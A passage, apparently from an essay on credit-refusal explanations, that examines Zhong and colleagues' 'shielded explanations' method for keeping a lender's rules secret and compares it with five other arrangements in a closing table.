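One proposed arrangement is a model that is interpretable but not transparent. The lender uses simple rules, keeps them secret, and gives each refused applicant a true explanation that reveals as little as possible about where the rules apply. The method, called FaithfulDefense, works on rule sets in which matching any one rule leads to a refusal. Some scorecards can be converted into this form.

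Suppose the example lender replaces its formula with two rules. One refuses everyone who earns less than $45,000 and has been in her job for less than five years. The other refuses everyone who owes more than $30,000. The refused applicant, with $40,000, two years and $10,000 of debt, matches the income and tenure rule. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether an explanation it has already given to someone else also fits her. If so, it repeats that one, which tells a copier nothing new.
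2. Otherwise it starts from the rule that she matched.
3. It lists other conditions that are true of her, such as "earns at least $35,000", "owes less than $15,000" and "has been in her job for more than a year".
4. It adds the conditions that leave the fewest people in the lender's records who fit the whole description, up to a maximum number.

If 300 people in the records match the rule, perhaps 90 of them earn at least $35,000, and 30 of those 90 owe less than $15,000. With two extra conditions allowed, her letter would read: "We refused you because you earn between $35,000 and $45,000, have been in your job for less than five years and owe less than $15,000." This explanation is true because everyone who fits the description is refused. But it covers 30 people instead of 300, so a copier would need at least ten such letters to map the whole group.

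Finding the best conditions is hard in general because the number of combinations grows quickly. Zhong and colleagues offer an exact method, which usually takes seconds, and a faster one, which adds the most restrictive condition at each step and usually takes less than a tenth of a second. The faster method provably excludes at least about 63% as many people as the best choice would.

They tested the method against copiers who could submit 2,000 invented applicants, chosen in one of three ways. The copiers knew the distribution of each input but not how the inputs were related. On all three datasets, shielded explanations with up to three extra conditions covered fewer of the refused people than either the bare rule or the rule with randomly chosen conditions. On the FICO and German data, copies made from shielded explanations were also usually less accurate, and sometimes no better than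 copies made without any explanation. The difference was less clear on the smallest dataset.

The explanations were also always correct, in that they never led the researchers to predict a refusal for someone the model had accepted. Explanations from LIME led to this error for 19.8% of accepted people in the FICO data, 15.7% in the German data and 3.3% in the loan approvals.

Even if it is accurate in this sense, the letter could mislead the refused applicant, who might conclude that her low debt counted against her. If she borrowed $25,000 more, she would leave the group described in the letter, but the lender would still refuse her, now under both rules. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but this would not warn her that some of the stated reasons are irrelevant.

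They argue that the added conditions are legitimate because the lender could split its rule in two, one for people who owe less than $15,000 and one for everyone else, without changing any decision. The letter would then state a complete rule of the new model. The argument is logically correct, but it would justify adding any fact that happened to be true of her. It also fits poorly with the American requirement that reasons be factors the lender actually scored, since debt played no part in the rule she matched.

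Shielding therefore increases the lender's discretion. If 30 other conditions are true of an applicant and the lender may add up to three, it can choose among 4,526 true explanations. A lender that ran the published program would pick the one that covers the fewest people, which protects its secrecy rather than helping the applicant. A lender with other aims could pick conditions that draw attention away from a suspicious one. Outsiders could catch a false letter by finding someone who fits the description and got a loan, but this gets harder as the description gets narrower, because fewer people fit it.

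Zhong and colleagues do not claim to offer recourse. They argue that applicants often cannot change the facts that matter, that lenders don't know what a change would require of an applicant, and that telling people which changes would help reveals which inputs the model uses. They add that the law requires explanations, not recourse. That is true of Regulation B, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has suggested counterfactuals as a suitable form of explanation. Shielded explanations would suit a lender that wants to prove its reasons are genuine without helping others copy its model. To limit its choice among possible explanations, the lender would have to commit to the published program and let an auditor check that it had used that program.

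For the example lender, the six arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Discretion it removes | Secret it costs | Who can check | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing or fixing the method | Switching methods between letters | Little, unless the distance measure exposes the weights | Auditors, and partly people who compare letters | No rule suits everyone |
| Fiduciary duty | Sending the letter that pays best, if the duty is strict | Possibly the threshold for the 9% loan | A court, after a complaint | Vague, and in conflict with duties to shareholders |
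| Binding promise | Moving the target or omitting conditions | All inputs, and one boundary point per letter | The applicant | The lender bears the risk of a recession |
| Confidential audit | Breaking a stated rule | None, unless someone leaks | The auditor | Needs a standard, and tells the applicant nothing |
| Published simple model | All choice among explanations of that model | The whole formula | Anyone | Rivals can copy it, and other models can stay hidden |
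| Shielded explanations | Giving false reasons | A small part of one rule per letter | An auditor | Adds true but irrelevant reasons |
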